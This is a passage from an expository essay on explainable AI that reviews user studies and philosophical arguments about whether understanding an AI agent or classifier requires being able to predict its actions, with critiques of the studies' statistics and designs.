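The new display nearly states one of these ideas. People got credit for writing that the agent picks the highest-scoring square or one of its top five, and the revised version listed the top five on the screen. Reading this fact off the display is a good way to learn it, if the aim is for people to know it. But repeating it is weaker evidence of a mental model than working out that the agent ignores its opponent, which the list did not state.

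The agent also changed during the session, because the researchers gave it one level of random noise in the first and third games and a different level in the second. They therefore discarded the answers to their final question, which asked people to describe the agent's approach as a whole. Anderson and colleagues had based their description scores on this question. The concept score instead relies on comments that people made during and between the games. Both groups saw the same changes in noise, so the changes can't easily explain a difference between the groups, but they make it less clear which descriptions were right. People lost points for calling the agent random, even though the researchers acknowledge that the noise made its behaviour less deterministic.

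### Two marginal differences

Hamid and colleagues concluded that the revised display significantly improved concept scores (p = 0.0489) and may have harmed predictions. The average prediction error, measured as absolute loss in value, was 0.1264 with the revised display and 0.1133 with the original (p = 0.0889). Taken at face value, only the improvement in concept scores is significant.

But the researchers used a one-tailed test for concept scores, which counts only differences in the expected direction as evidence, and a two-tailed test for prediction error, which counts differences in either direction. Doubling the one-tailed p-value to make the two comparable gives about 0.098, so the improvement in descriptions is no more significant than the decline in predictions.

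They used a one-tailed test because all the earlier studies they found of this design method had reported benefits. This is a good reason to expect an improvement, but it does not rule out harm, and the prediction results suggest that a well-meant change to a display can backfire.

The p-value for predictions has a different problem. When researchers compare groups of people, the error degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information for estimating random variation) should be the number of people minus the number of groups. With 69 people in two groups, that is 67, which matches the test of concept scores. The test of prediction errors has 997, which only makes sense if the analysis used predictions as its unit instead of people. Sixty-nine people making 17 predictions each would produce 1,173 predictions, and 1,031 usable ones divided among two groups and 17 moves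 would give 997 degrees of freedom.

This matters because 17 predictions from one person are less informative than 17 from different people. If some people are consistently better at predicting than others, the analysis understates the uncertainty and the true p-value is above 0.0889. The extra error is also small, at 0.013, which is close to the gap of 0.0109 between the agent's top two squares in one of Koujalgi and colleagues' positions. The evidence that the revised display made predictions worse overall is therefore weak, but there is no sign that it made them better.

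Both studies also assigned whole sessions, rather than individual people, to a version of the display. Hamid and colleagues ran 17 sessions of two to six people. Participants worked on their own, so this probably made little difference, but anything unusual about one session would have affected several people who saw the same version.

### Game 1, Move 9

People's predictions differed more between the two displays on some moves than on average, most strikingly on the ninth move of the first game. Before predicting that move, people with the revised display could see the agent's five favourite squares from its previous move. The opponent had moved since then, so the list was out of date. The agent took F3, which was not on the list. Only 8 of the 35 people with the revised display predicted F3, compared with 20 of the 34 with the original display.

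Hamid and colleagues blame the list for the gap, since ten people in the revised group based their prediction on one of its five squares, compared with five in the original group, which had no list. The list probably did mislead some people, but it can account for less than half of the gap, because the revised group had 12 fewer correct answers and only five more answers from the list. Most of the wrong answers in the revised group were neither F3 nor one of the five squares.

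Another possible explanation is that part of what improved the revised group's descriptions also made F3 harder to predict. According to the researchers, predicting F3 required people to compare the agent's scores over its past four moves and to look at the board with blocking the opponent in mind. Yet the most valuable correct idea in the concept score, worth 15 points, is that the agent doesn't consider its opponent's moves. Someone who believed this would have had little reason to expect a block, and more people in the revised group expressed this idea at some point. The published figures don't show who already held it at Move 9, so this explanation can't be confirmed or ruled out.

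One move out of 17 is also limited evidence. A gap of 20 to 8 would be very unlikely to arise by chance on a move the researchers had chosen in advance, but a gap that large is several times more likely to arise by chance somewhere among 17 moves.

On other moves the list was useful. Before the sixth move of the second game, it included square G2, which was still a good choice when the agent moved again. People with the revised display were about 9% more likely to predict G2, and their average error was lower. Over the 14 predictions they made after seeing some explanations, people with the revised display chose a square from the previous top five an average of 3.85 times, against 3.50 for those with the original, or about one extra choice for every three participants. The researchers report this difference as significant (p = 0.0134), though again they seem to have counted predictions and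 not people.

### Scoring the same predictions in two ways

*Loss in Value*, a 2025 workshop paper by Hamid and colleagues, compared the groups move by move and found mixed effects. Loss in value differed between the groups on six of the 17 moves. The revised group did better on three of these, where the game had continued along similar lines, and worse on the other three, where the previous top five had become a poor guide. An average over all 17 moves combines these better and worse results. Anderson and colleagues had also found, with the tank, that an explanation's usefulness depended heavily on the decision.

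The only difference the reanalysis found with right-or-wrong scoring was on the last move of the third game, and it concludes that this kind of scoring can be very misleading. However, it relied on boxplots, which show each group's median and spread, to judge both sets of differences, and did not report a statistical test for each move. Boxplots are a poor way to display answers that can only be right or wrong. On Game 1, Move 9, 59% of answers were correct in one group and 23% in the other, a large difference under right-or-wrong scoring. The reanalysis is good evidence that the revised display helped on some moves and hurt on others, but it makes right-or-wrong scoring look less sensitive than it is.

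### Why might descriptions and predictions come apart?

Hamid and colleagues suggest two explanations from theories of how people think and learn. One is that describing an agent requires factual knowledge, while predicting it requires procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something. Someone can learn the fact "the agent doesn't consider its opponent" from a display and write it down. Choosing one square out of 36 is a skill, because a person has to apply several such facts to a position and decide which matters most. People usually acquire skills through practice, so an explanation that teaches only facts might improve descriptions long before it improves predictions.

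This is plausible, but participants did get some practice, since they saw the agent's real move after each of their 17 predictions. In the tank game, people made 14 predictions with the same kind of feedback and no group improved. If people need practice, they must need more than a two-hour session provides, or a kind that draws their attention to why a prediction failed. A longer study could check whether predictions catch up with descriptions over time.

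The researchers also suggest that people rely on mental shortcuts unless something makes them think analytically. The top-five list is an easy shortcut because it looks like expert advice and is always on the screen. Working out Game 1, Move 9 took much more effort because it meant comparing several earlier decisions. The researchers propose borrowing "cognitive forcing" techniques, which push people to think analytically. Other researchers have used these techniques to reduce overreliance on AI advice.

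The tank game results are a problem for this account if the account means that careful thinking generally leads to better predictions. The people who spent the most time and tried to use all the information did worst at three decisions. At decision 6, the shortcut "it will attack the weakest enemy" gave the right answer. A shortcut works when it fits the situation, and extra thought helps only if people can tell which information is relevant. Neither experiment was designed to test these theories against each other, and Hamid and colleagues proposed theirs after a result surprised them.

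Anderson and colleagues assume instead that a good mental model lets a person understand a system's behaviour, and a *very* good one lets them predict it. If they are right, both groups of researchers may have improved people's mental models, but not enough to affect their predictions. This would explain why predictions failed to improve, but not why they sometimes got worse.

### Comparing individuals

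All these results compare group averages. To find out whether good describers tend to be good predictors, researchers would need to correlate the two scores across individuals. Hamid and colleagues collected the necessary data but list both scores for only five people. Of those five, the person with the highest concept score (207) had the largest average prediction error (0.142), and the person with the lowest concept score (45) had the second-smallest error (0.074). Five people are far too few to establish a pattern, but the same table for all 69 would be more informative than another comparison of averages.

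Concept scores and prediction errors may also rank men and women differently. Women's median concept score was 44 points below men's with the original display and 24 points below with the revised one, which suggests that the men understood the agent better. But in the workshop paper, Hamid and colleagues report that women made significantly smaller prediction errors than men with both displays. The 2024 paper had reported no significant gender differences in prediction error, so this finding may depend on the choice of test. If the finding holds up, which group appears to have the better mental models depends on which measure a researcher uses.

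Hamid and colleagues published their study, with the same main results, in *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems* in 2026. Both main differences are marginal, so a replication with more people would be valuable. The dblp bibliography for the lead researcher, Md Montaser Hamid, last updated in March 2026, lists no replication, but it would not include replications by other teams. For now, the evidence comes from overlapping teams of researchers, who used two simple games and recruited participants at one university.

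## If you understand an agent, must you be able to predict it?

A sceptic could say that the people who wrote better descriptions in those two studies hadn't really understood the agent, because otherwise they would have predicted it better. The argument behind this objection is simple:

1. Understanding an agent means having a mental model of it that you can run in your head.
2. Running an accurate mental model on the agent's current situation gives you its next action.
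3. Therefore, if you can't predict its next action, you don't understand it.

Researchers often defend a milder view. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines "simulatability" as how well someone can predict a system's outputs when given its explanations. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to explain their own behaviour, uses this as its standard for a useful explanation. But an explanation can teach people something without helping them predict. The argument above rules this out, since its conclusion is that no one understands an agent they can't predict.

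### Learning to predict an image classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a 2021 paper by Colin, Fel and colleagues, states the strong view in its title. The paper starts from the linear classifier, a program that adds up weighted features of an input and compares the total with a threshold. People usually regard linear classifiers as easy to interpret, and Colin and colleagues think this is because a person can work out the output for any input. They generalise that we understand a model's rules if we can use them to predict its output. This makes prediction sufficient for understanding, whereas the title makes it necessary.

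One argument for using prediction as a test is that if an explanation lets people infer precise rules from past cases, they should be able to anticipate new cases by applying those rules correctly. This is hard to dispute only because it assumes that the rules are precise and that people apply them correctly.

The experiment used image classifiers, which give each picture one label instead of choosing a series of actions. Of the 1,150 people recruited online, 723 passed a screening that removed anyone who made a mistake in a practice round of predictions. The results therefore describe people who could already do a simple version of the task.

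There were three scenarios, each with a different reason for wanting an explanation:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and the explanation should help people discover this bias.
- **Leaves.** The classifier told two plant families apart by fine details such as veins and edges, and the explanation should help people learn its strategy.
- **Red foxes and kit foxes.** The classifier often confused the two, and the explanation should help people understand its mistakes.

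The explanations were heatmaps highlighting the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier. In each scenario, six groups each saw heatmaps made by a different method, and a seventh group saw none. An eighth group saw heatmaps that highlighted whatever was visually striking, regardless of the classifier, to control for the possibility that having something extra to look at made people pay more attention.

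In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. The heatmaps appeared only while they were studying, so nobody could read an answer off one during the test. In the two animal scenarios, the classifier was wrong about half of the pictures, so a person who named the animal they saw would score about 50%.

Colin and colleagues scored each method by dividing the accuracy of people who had seen its heatmaps by the accuracy of people who had seen none:

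Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer for picture x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is a person's prediction of that answer after studying K pictures with heatmaps, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is a person's prediction after studying the same pictures without heatmaps. An overall Utility score combines the three rounds, and a score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference.

| Scenario | Average accuracy without heatmaps | Average accuracy with the best method | Utility of the best method | Methods significantly better than no heatmap |
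|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% | 1.34 | 3 of 6 |
| Leaves | 75% | 85% | 1.13 | 3 of 6 |
| Foxes | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | None |

The benefits in the husky and leaf scenarios look real. Heatmaps that didn't depend on the classifier scored 0.95 and 1.02 there, so extra attention can't explain the gains. The best method also depended on what the classifier was using. A method that produces coarse heatmaps did best when the classifier relied on the background. A method that picks out individual pixels was among the two best for leaf veins but among the two worst for backgrounds.

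Utility scores are harder to compare between scenarios, because people without heatmaps already got 75% of the leaves right. Even perfect predictions for the leaves would have scored only about 1.33, slightly less than the best method scored for huskies.

The experiment is good evidence that heatmaps sometimes help people predict a classifier. It can't show that people who fail to predict also fail to understand, because Colin and colleagues didn't measure understanding separately. Their score also supports a weaker claim than their title makes, because it compares people who had an explanation with people who didn't, without requiring either group to reach a particular level of accuracy.

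### Explanation as prediction after the fact

Philosophers argued about the link between explanation and prediction long before explainable AI existed. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that the two have the same logical structure. In their account, you explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions at the time.

For example, if you plunge a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms too, and it rises because it expands more than glass does. Anyone who knew the relevant laws and conditions beforehand could have deduced what the mercury would do. The same deduction is a prediction if you make it before the event and an explanation if you make it afterwards.

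Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone could have used it to predict the event. They knew that everyday explanations often don't meet this standard, and considered those explanations incomplete. For example, if a car overturns because a tyre burst at high speed, you could not have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright.

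The philosopher Michael Scriven argued against the idea in 1959 with two examples. One was evolutionary biology, which he thought could explain what has evolved but not predict what will evolve. Biologists may be able to explain why a species died out once they know how its surroundings changed, even though nobody could have foreseen the change.

Scriven's other example was paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, so if a patient has paresis, their untreated syphilis explains why. But according to Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, only about 25% of untreated patients develop paresis, so the best prediction for any one of them is that they won't.

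A defender of Hempel and Oppenheim can reply that untreated syphilis is only part of the explanation, since it doesn't explain why this patient developed paresis and three others did not. If doctors knew what made the difference, they could also predict which patients would develop paresis. Salmon agrees that Scriven's examples don't refute the original claim, because Hempel and Oppenheim were writing about explanations from which the event follows logically, and anyone who has such an explanation before the event can use it to predict the event. But he thinks paresis is a strong objection to a broader version of the claim that includes statistical explanations.

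The dispute also applies to AI agents. If understanding an agent means knowing its complete policy and being able to work out what that policy implies, then anyone who understands a non-random agent can predict it. This is true by definition, but we can't conclude anything from it about people who understand the agent only partly, as nearly everyone in a prediction study does.

Hempel and Oppenheim were also discussing arguments on paper, where the length of a deduction doesn't matter, whereas the sceptic is talking about what a person can do in their head in a minute or two.

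### Knowing the rule without the scores

Someone may know that the tic-tac-toe agent takes the square with the highest score, and know what the scores mean. Apart from some randomness, that is how the agent picks its moves. But to predict the next move, they would also need the scores for that position, which a neural network computes using far more arithmetic than anyone can do in their head. In practice they will look for squares that seem promising to them, so their accuracy will depend partly on whether the agent also gives those squares high scores.

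Colin and colleagues recognise that a list of all of a classifier's parameters would contain everything needed to predict its answers, but would be far too complex for a person to use. They expect the most useful explanations to leave out some of this information so that they are easier to follow. But the missing detail may be what decides a close case. When the agent's top two squares are almost tied, a simple summary of its strategy is unlikely to reveal which one it prefers.

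The fox pictures may be an example of this. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed there because they show which part of an image a classifier uses but not which feature it detects there. A person could learn that the ears matter without learning whether the classifier responds to pointed ears or round ones. In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less helpful when the highlighted parts of the two categories looked alike, as they did for the foxes under all six methods. The evidence comes from only three scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios could explain the result.

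If they are right, some participants may have worked out that the classifier uses the ears and still predicted no better than people who had worked out nothing. The scores can't show whether this happened.

The sceptic could insist that knowing about the ears isn't real understanding. But then "understanding" would just mean the ability to predict, and a prediction score would no longer be evidence of anything more than that ability. It would also mean that engineers who design and train a large neural network don't understand it in any respect unless they can do its calculations in their heads.

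*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more moderate position, treating prediction as one of several abilities that count as evidence of understanding, though none captures it completely. In the study, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify charts, using heatmaps whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Even among the people whose heatmaps were entirely correct, only some predicted well above chance. A correct explanation therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions, although many of these people may not have understood it.

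### How chance limits accuracy

The sceptic is also wrong to assume that an accurate mental model always gives you the agent's next action, because the agent may act partly at random. Suppose it picks at random among three moves that it values equally. A person who knows everything about the agent would still predict the right move only a third of the time.

More generally, let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and let g(a) be the probability that a person predicts a. The person's expected accuracy is

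Σₐ g(a) · π(a|s) ≤ maxₐ π(a|s)

A person's chance of correctly predicting the agent's next action is an average of the agent's probabilities for each action, weighted by how often the person names that action. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the best anyone can do is always name the most likely action. They will then be right as often as the agent takes that action.

If an agent chooses its actions randomly, running an exact copy of it usually predicts its next action less accurately than always guessing the most likely one. For example, if the agent takes three actions with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a person who always guesses the most likely action will be right 60% of the time. If they instead ran the copy and reported what it did, they would be right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, because the copy makes its own random choices.

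The limit on prediction accuracy can be low in real studies. When the tic-tac-toe agent's top two squares are almost tied, it may be only about 1.1 times as likely to pick the best as the second-best. Even if it always picked one of those two, someone who understood it perfectly would predict its move correctly only about 53% of the time.

Many programs break ties by taking the first option in a list rather than choosing at random, which makes the agent fully predictable to anyone who knows the list's order. But that order is an accident of the code, and someone who doesn't know it isn't missing anything important about how the agent plays.

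Researchers who have access to the agent's probabilities can calculate the limit on accuracy for their test by averaging the highest move probability in each position. For example, if half of the positions have one certain move and the other half have three equally likely moves, the limit is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ ≈ 67%. A participant who scores 60% on this test has done well, because the limit is 67%, though it would look as if they had misunderstood the agent 40% of the time.

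The problem is more fundamental in physics. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued, against Hempel and Oppenheim, that quantum mechanics can explain single events that are impossible to predict under the theory itself. Douglas recounts this objection in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*.

### What understanding should still let you predict

Still, if someone can't predict anything about an agent better than a stranger can, they probably don't understand it. Even in the three-way tie, a person who knows which three moves the agent values equally will predict its move correctly a third of the time, while a blind guess among 36 squares will be right about 3% of the time. That person can also confidently rule out the other 33 squares.

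Douglas defends a similar view of scientific explanation. She agrees with the critics that an explanation need not have been able to predict the event it explains, but argues that it should help people make new predictions, which they can use to test it. She draws on de Regt and Dieks (2003), *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, for the idea that people who understand a theory can see intuitively what follows from it.

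This also gives her an answer to Scriven. Evolutionary theory predicts which kinds of fossils should turn up in rocks of a certain age, and it predicts that nobody will find human fossils alongside those of a *Tyrannosaurus*, even if it does not predict the next new species. Winther (2009), in *Prediction in Selectionist Evolutionary Theory*, also argues that the theory makes novel predictions, with parallel changes in *E. coli* as one of his cases.

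Paresis is a similar case. Suppose two doctors each see 100 patients, 20 of whom have untreated syphilis, and five of those 20 go on to develop paresis. One doctor knows the cause, and the other knows only that 5% of patients get the disease. If they have to answer yes or no for each patient, both should always say no, and both will be right for 95 of the 100. If they give probabilities instead, the doctor who knows the cause can say 25% for the untreated patients and 0% for everyone else. Her average Brier score is 0.075, against 0.095 for the doctor who says 5% for everyone (lower is better). Her understanding improves her predictions, but a test that accepts only yes or no can't detect the improvement.

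Changing the situation can reveal understanding too. Suppose both paths in the grid game are equally short and safe, and the triangle picks one at random. Someone who knows that the triangle avoids blue squares will predict its direction no better than someone who doesn't. If a researcher then puts a blue square beside the upper path, the first person will predict that the triangle goes down, and the second will still be guessing.

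The hardest cases are insights into something that barely affects the agent's actions, such as the tank's "paranoia" about harming its own side. Noticing the paranoia could still help people predict what the reward bars would show at the next decision, or that the expected penalties would shrink if the researchers retrained the agent without random attacks. The link between understanding and prediction holds here only if predictions about the agent's estimates and training also count, not just predictions about its actions.

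If so many kinds of prediction are allowed, a researcher with a disappointing result could always think of another prediction that the explanation might have improved. To avoid this, researchers need to say before the study which predictions should improve if people have understood what the explanation was meant to teach.

Only a fairly modest version of the sceptic's claim is right. If you understand some aspect of an agent, you should be better than someone who doesn't at predictions that depend on that aspect, as long as you have the information and time to work them out. Failing to predict the next action is evidence against your understanding only if that understanding would have been enough to narrow down the action. Knowing that the tic-tac-toe agent ignores its opponent's moves doesn't tell you which of the 36 squares it will choose, so the people who learned this in Hamid and colleagues'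 study could have understood it and still predicted badly. A fairer test would have been to show them positions in which the opponent was about to win and ask how likely the agent was to block.

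## Can people predict an agent correctly without understanding it?

A correct prediction can also mislead a researcher. Someone who correctly predicts that the triangle in the grid game will go up may have worked out that it avoids blue squares. But they may also have been right without understanding the agent at all, and this can happen in at least four ways.

### Being right for the wrong reasons

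Some situations have an obvious move, as the easy decisions in the tank game did, and predicting it correctly is weak evidence that someone understands the agent. Suppose 75% of people who don't understand an agent would answer a question correctly. People who do understand it can be at most 1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.3 times as likely to be right. On a question that only 25% of people without that understanding would get right, they could be up to four times as likely.

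People also project their own judgement onto AI systems. In the board game, a cautious player who would block the opponent may predict that the agent will block, and be right only because the agent happens to be cautious too. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people who have no explanation expect an AI to decide as they would, and that people who get one compare it with the explanation they would have given. Participants saw 89 pictures, 59 of which an image classifier had got wrong, and were asked which of two labels the classifier had chosen. The theory's forecasts for each picture correlated strongly with participants' answers (0.86). However, the forecasts started from the answers of people who had no explanation, so the correlation is better evidence of how explanations change people's expectations than of projection itself.

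Projection can fail to show up in a group's average prediction. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* distinguishes self-projection, where you expect an AI to share your own traits, such as your appetite for risk, from anthropomorphic projection, where you expect its choices to be closer to people's choices than they are. In the paper's model, self-projection doesn't affect the average prediction, because cautious and bold people err in opposite directions. But people who resemble the agent will still score well at predicting it.

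People can also predict an agent correctly by copying a pattern. Someone who has watched the triangle go up on five similar maps can say "up" for the sixth without wondering why. *ALMANACS* (2023), a set of tests for explanations of language models, notes that you can often predict a system on familiar kinds of input by interpolating between answers you have already seen. The top-five list in the revised board game display encouraged a similar shortcut, which misled people once the game had progressed.

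Finally, the explanation may contain the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, describe a question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion. A language model's explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A reader can pick "exhaustion" from this explanation without seeing the question.

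### Knowing the next move but not the goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowing an agent's next move tells you about what it is trying to do. They used a task they call goal identification, in which a person says which objective an agent learned to pursue. They chose it because reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible over a whole game, so someone looking for a fault needs to know what the agent is working towards as well as what it will do next.

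They used the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player moves around a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill or blue ghost.
- **Survive:** half a point for every time step the agent stays alive.
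- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

One hundred people recruited online each answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. In each question, they saw one situation from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals they thought the agent was pursuing. That gave 400 answers for each kind of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

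| What people saw | Goal identified correctly | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Its next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heatmap of what most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The people who read the agent's next action would have scored 100% on a task of predicting that action. Yet they identified the agent's goal only 115 times out of 400, when guessing would give about 100. Guessing would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 9% of the time.

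Even this small advantage came entirely from the survival agent, whose goal participants identified 46.5% of the time. For the other three goals they averaged about 23%. They chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions, although it was correct for only 100. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die. If so, this looks like projection again, which produced correct answers when the agent's goal was sensible.

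People can also identify an agent's goal without understanding how it plays. Those who saw the expected rewards did much better with the agent that was trying to lose a life (50.5%) than with the other three (about 30% on average). It was the only agent with negative rewards, so they could recognise it from the minus sign alone. The heatmaps seem to have misled people, as the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Even people who watched the videos were often confused, and slightly more of them thought the dot-eating agent was after pills and ghosts (46) than identified its goal correctly (41).

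Participants were also overconfident. With the next-action descriptions, they said they were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those answers were correct. Of the 48 answers they were *very* confident in, only 20.8% were correct. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the videos, but about 43% of the confident answers were still wrong. The ratings in the table are just as poor a guide to accuracy, since participants felt they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, even though the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers.

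Each question in the study showed only one situation, which is an important limit. Moving left might make sense both for an agent that wants dots and for one that is running from a ghost. Many actions together would reveal more. If each action is 1.5 times as likely under the agent's true goal as under a rival goal, and each counts as independent evidence, then ten actions favour the true goal by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. This may partly explain why the videos, which showed a run of actions, worked best, although they differed from the other explanations in several ways.

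Participants also read the next action instead of working it out. This study shows that a person can be right about a single move with almost no idea what the move is for. It doesn't show the same for someone who can predict an agent in many unfamiliar situations, and that person has probably learned something about the agent's aims.

### Simulating a model and missing its mistakes

People often want to understand a system so that they can tell when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether an explanation that helps people simulate a system also helps them notice its mistakes. Their four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, used a formula for pricing apartments in New York, a much simpler system than an agent.

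The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only the prices it produced. The formula used either two or eight features of an apartment, and another group had no model. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and prices, so those groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, people guessed the model's price, then saw it, then estimated the apartment's actual sale price.

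The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

According to the 2021 version of the paper, people who saw this formula were off by an average of $132,000 when predicting the model's prices. The averages for the other three groups with a model ranged from $206,000 to $261,000. On this result alone, the short, visible formula would have been a clear success.

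But the experiment also included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too much, because it adds the full $350,000 for every extra bathroom. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth. Seeing the short formula didn't help with ordinary apartments either. People would have done better by following their model more closely, but those who saw the short formula followed it no more closely than those who saw only the prices from the eight-feature model.

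These results don't show that good simulators are worse at spotting errors. The comparison for the odd apartment combined people who saw the two-feature formula with people who saw the eight-feature one, and the eight-feature group simulated the model worst. The researchers also compared groups, not individuals, so we don't know whether the people who simulated the model best were the ones who missed its mistake.

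The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, gives a cleaner comparison because it used only the two-feature model and left out the simulation step. For the same odd apartment, people who saw the formula estimated $1.43 million on average, while people who saw only the price estimated $1.32 million. When a message pointed out the unusual layout, both groups averaged $1.27 million. The formula had made people much better at simulating the model, but without that message it also made them worse at correcting the model, by about $110,000 on average.

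Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the apartment in front of them. This fits the result of their third experiment, in which 1,000 people had to look at the layouts and price every apartment themselves before they saw any model. Seeing the formula then made no clear difference to how well they corrected the model. The researchers also suggest that people in the first two experiments anchored on their own guess about the model's price, which was still on the screen when they gave their final estimate. If the model's price was wrong, an accurate guess would have pulled their estimate toward the error. But anchoring can't be the whole explanation, since people who saw the formula were still worse at correcting the model in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed its price.

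In one sense, the people who saw the formula understood the model very well, because they knew the rule and could apply it. But they often missed where the rule breaks down. For example, someone can correctly multiply three bathrooms by $350,000 without asking why a one-bedroom apartment would have three. The participants were members of the public who used a simple formula for a short time, and experts might do better. The experiments still show that a simulation score is a poor substitute for directly testing whether people catch a system's errors.

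### How to rule out the shortcuts

Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* is an early example of a test that prevents most of these shortcuts. It covered five explanation methods and two systems, one that judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers tested 32 undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics and analysed 2,166 of their predictions.

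Researchers first measured how well people could predict a system's output without explanations. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the system's decisions and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. Average accuracy in the first round, across all the tests, was 62.7% for reviews and 70.7% for incomes. A researcher who saw only the later scores might have credited the explanations with that accuracy too. Subtracting the first score from the second removes most of the accuracy that comes from obvious answers, projection and copying.

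Hase and Bansal claim that any improvement must therefore be due to the explanations. This is a little too strong, because seeing the examples and trying the questions a second time could also have helped. A separate group that repeats the test without explanations would rule out this possibility.

The test cases were also different from the examples that came with explanations, so participants couldn't find the answers in the explanations. This matters a great deal for a method like LIME, because each LIME explanation showed participants the system's predicted output. LIME explains one decision by fitting a simple formula to the system's behaviour on similar inputs. People can still copy patterns if the new cases closely resemble the old ones, so *ALMANACS* uses test cases that differ in kind from the explained ones.

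To keep people from scoring well by giving the obvious answer, Hase and Bansal balanced the forward test so that the system was wrong on half of the cases, much as the classifier was on the animal pictures in Colin and colleagues' study. Their review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so someone who just named each review's true sentiment would score about 81% on a random sample but 50% on the balanced test. The equivalent for an agent is to include situations where it does something a sensible player wouldn't.

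A score on a balanced test does not measure how often the person would be right in ordinary use. A test with only surprising situations can also produce a floor effect, as happened with the tank's counter-intuitive decisions. It is probably best to include both surprising and ordinary situations and report the results separately.

The researchers also made participants answer every question. An explanation that applies to only a few questions may look better than it is if participants can skip the rest.

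With these controls, most of the explanations had no clear effect. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points for incomes (p = 0.014). A method that compares each case with a similar known one raised accuracy by 9.5 points when people had to predict the output for an edited input (p = 0.032). But the paper reports 20 such comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The margins of error were also around ±10 points, so the study could easily have missed real benefits. As in the Ms. Pac-Man study, people's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how well they predicted. For reviews, rating an explanation 5 instead of 4 (out of 7) was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

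Separate test cases are not an option if the researcher wants to know whether a written explanation fits the decision it comes with. Hase, Zhang and colleagues propose a correction for this situation. They had a second language model act as the observer and predict each answer in three ways: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, they count it as leaking the answer. They then calculate how much adding the explanation to the question improves accuracy, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two results:

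LAS = ½ (gain for non-leaking explanations + gain for leaking explanations)

The correction can reverse a comparison. On a set of common-sense questions, the observer predicted 92.3% of one model's answers when given that model's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given explanations written by people. The model's explanations looked slightly better before the correction, but after it the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero.

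An explanation can leak the answer and still be good, since a good reason often makes its conclusion obvious. The researchers estimate that people's written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and about 97% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that very frequent leakage may keep the correction from working. If 970 explanations out of 1,000 leak, the other 30 determine half of the score, so a few odd cases among them can change the result.

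These controls apply to groups or to sets of questions, so to find out how one person arrived at a particular answer, researchers need to ask. The reasons "it went up last time" and "the lower path runs past a blue square" can lead to the same correct prediction, but only the second shows any insight into the agent. *Micro-entries* recommends asking people for their reasons repeatedly during a session, and notes that people quickly forget or misremember their own thinking. Written reasons can also mislead, because a participant may repeat a sentence from the explanation. They are more convincing when the person applies the idea to a situation the explanation didn't cover.

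## Which decisions of a self-driving car does a person need to predict?

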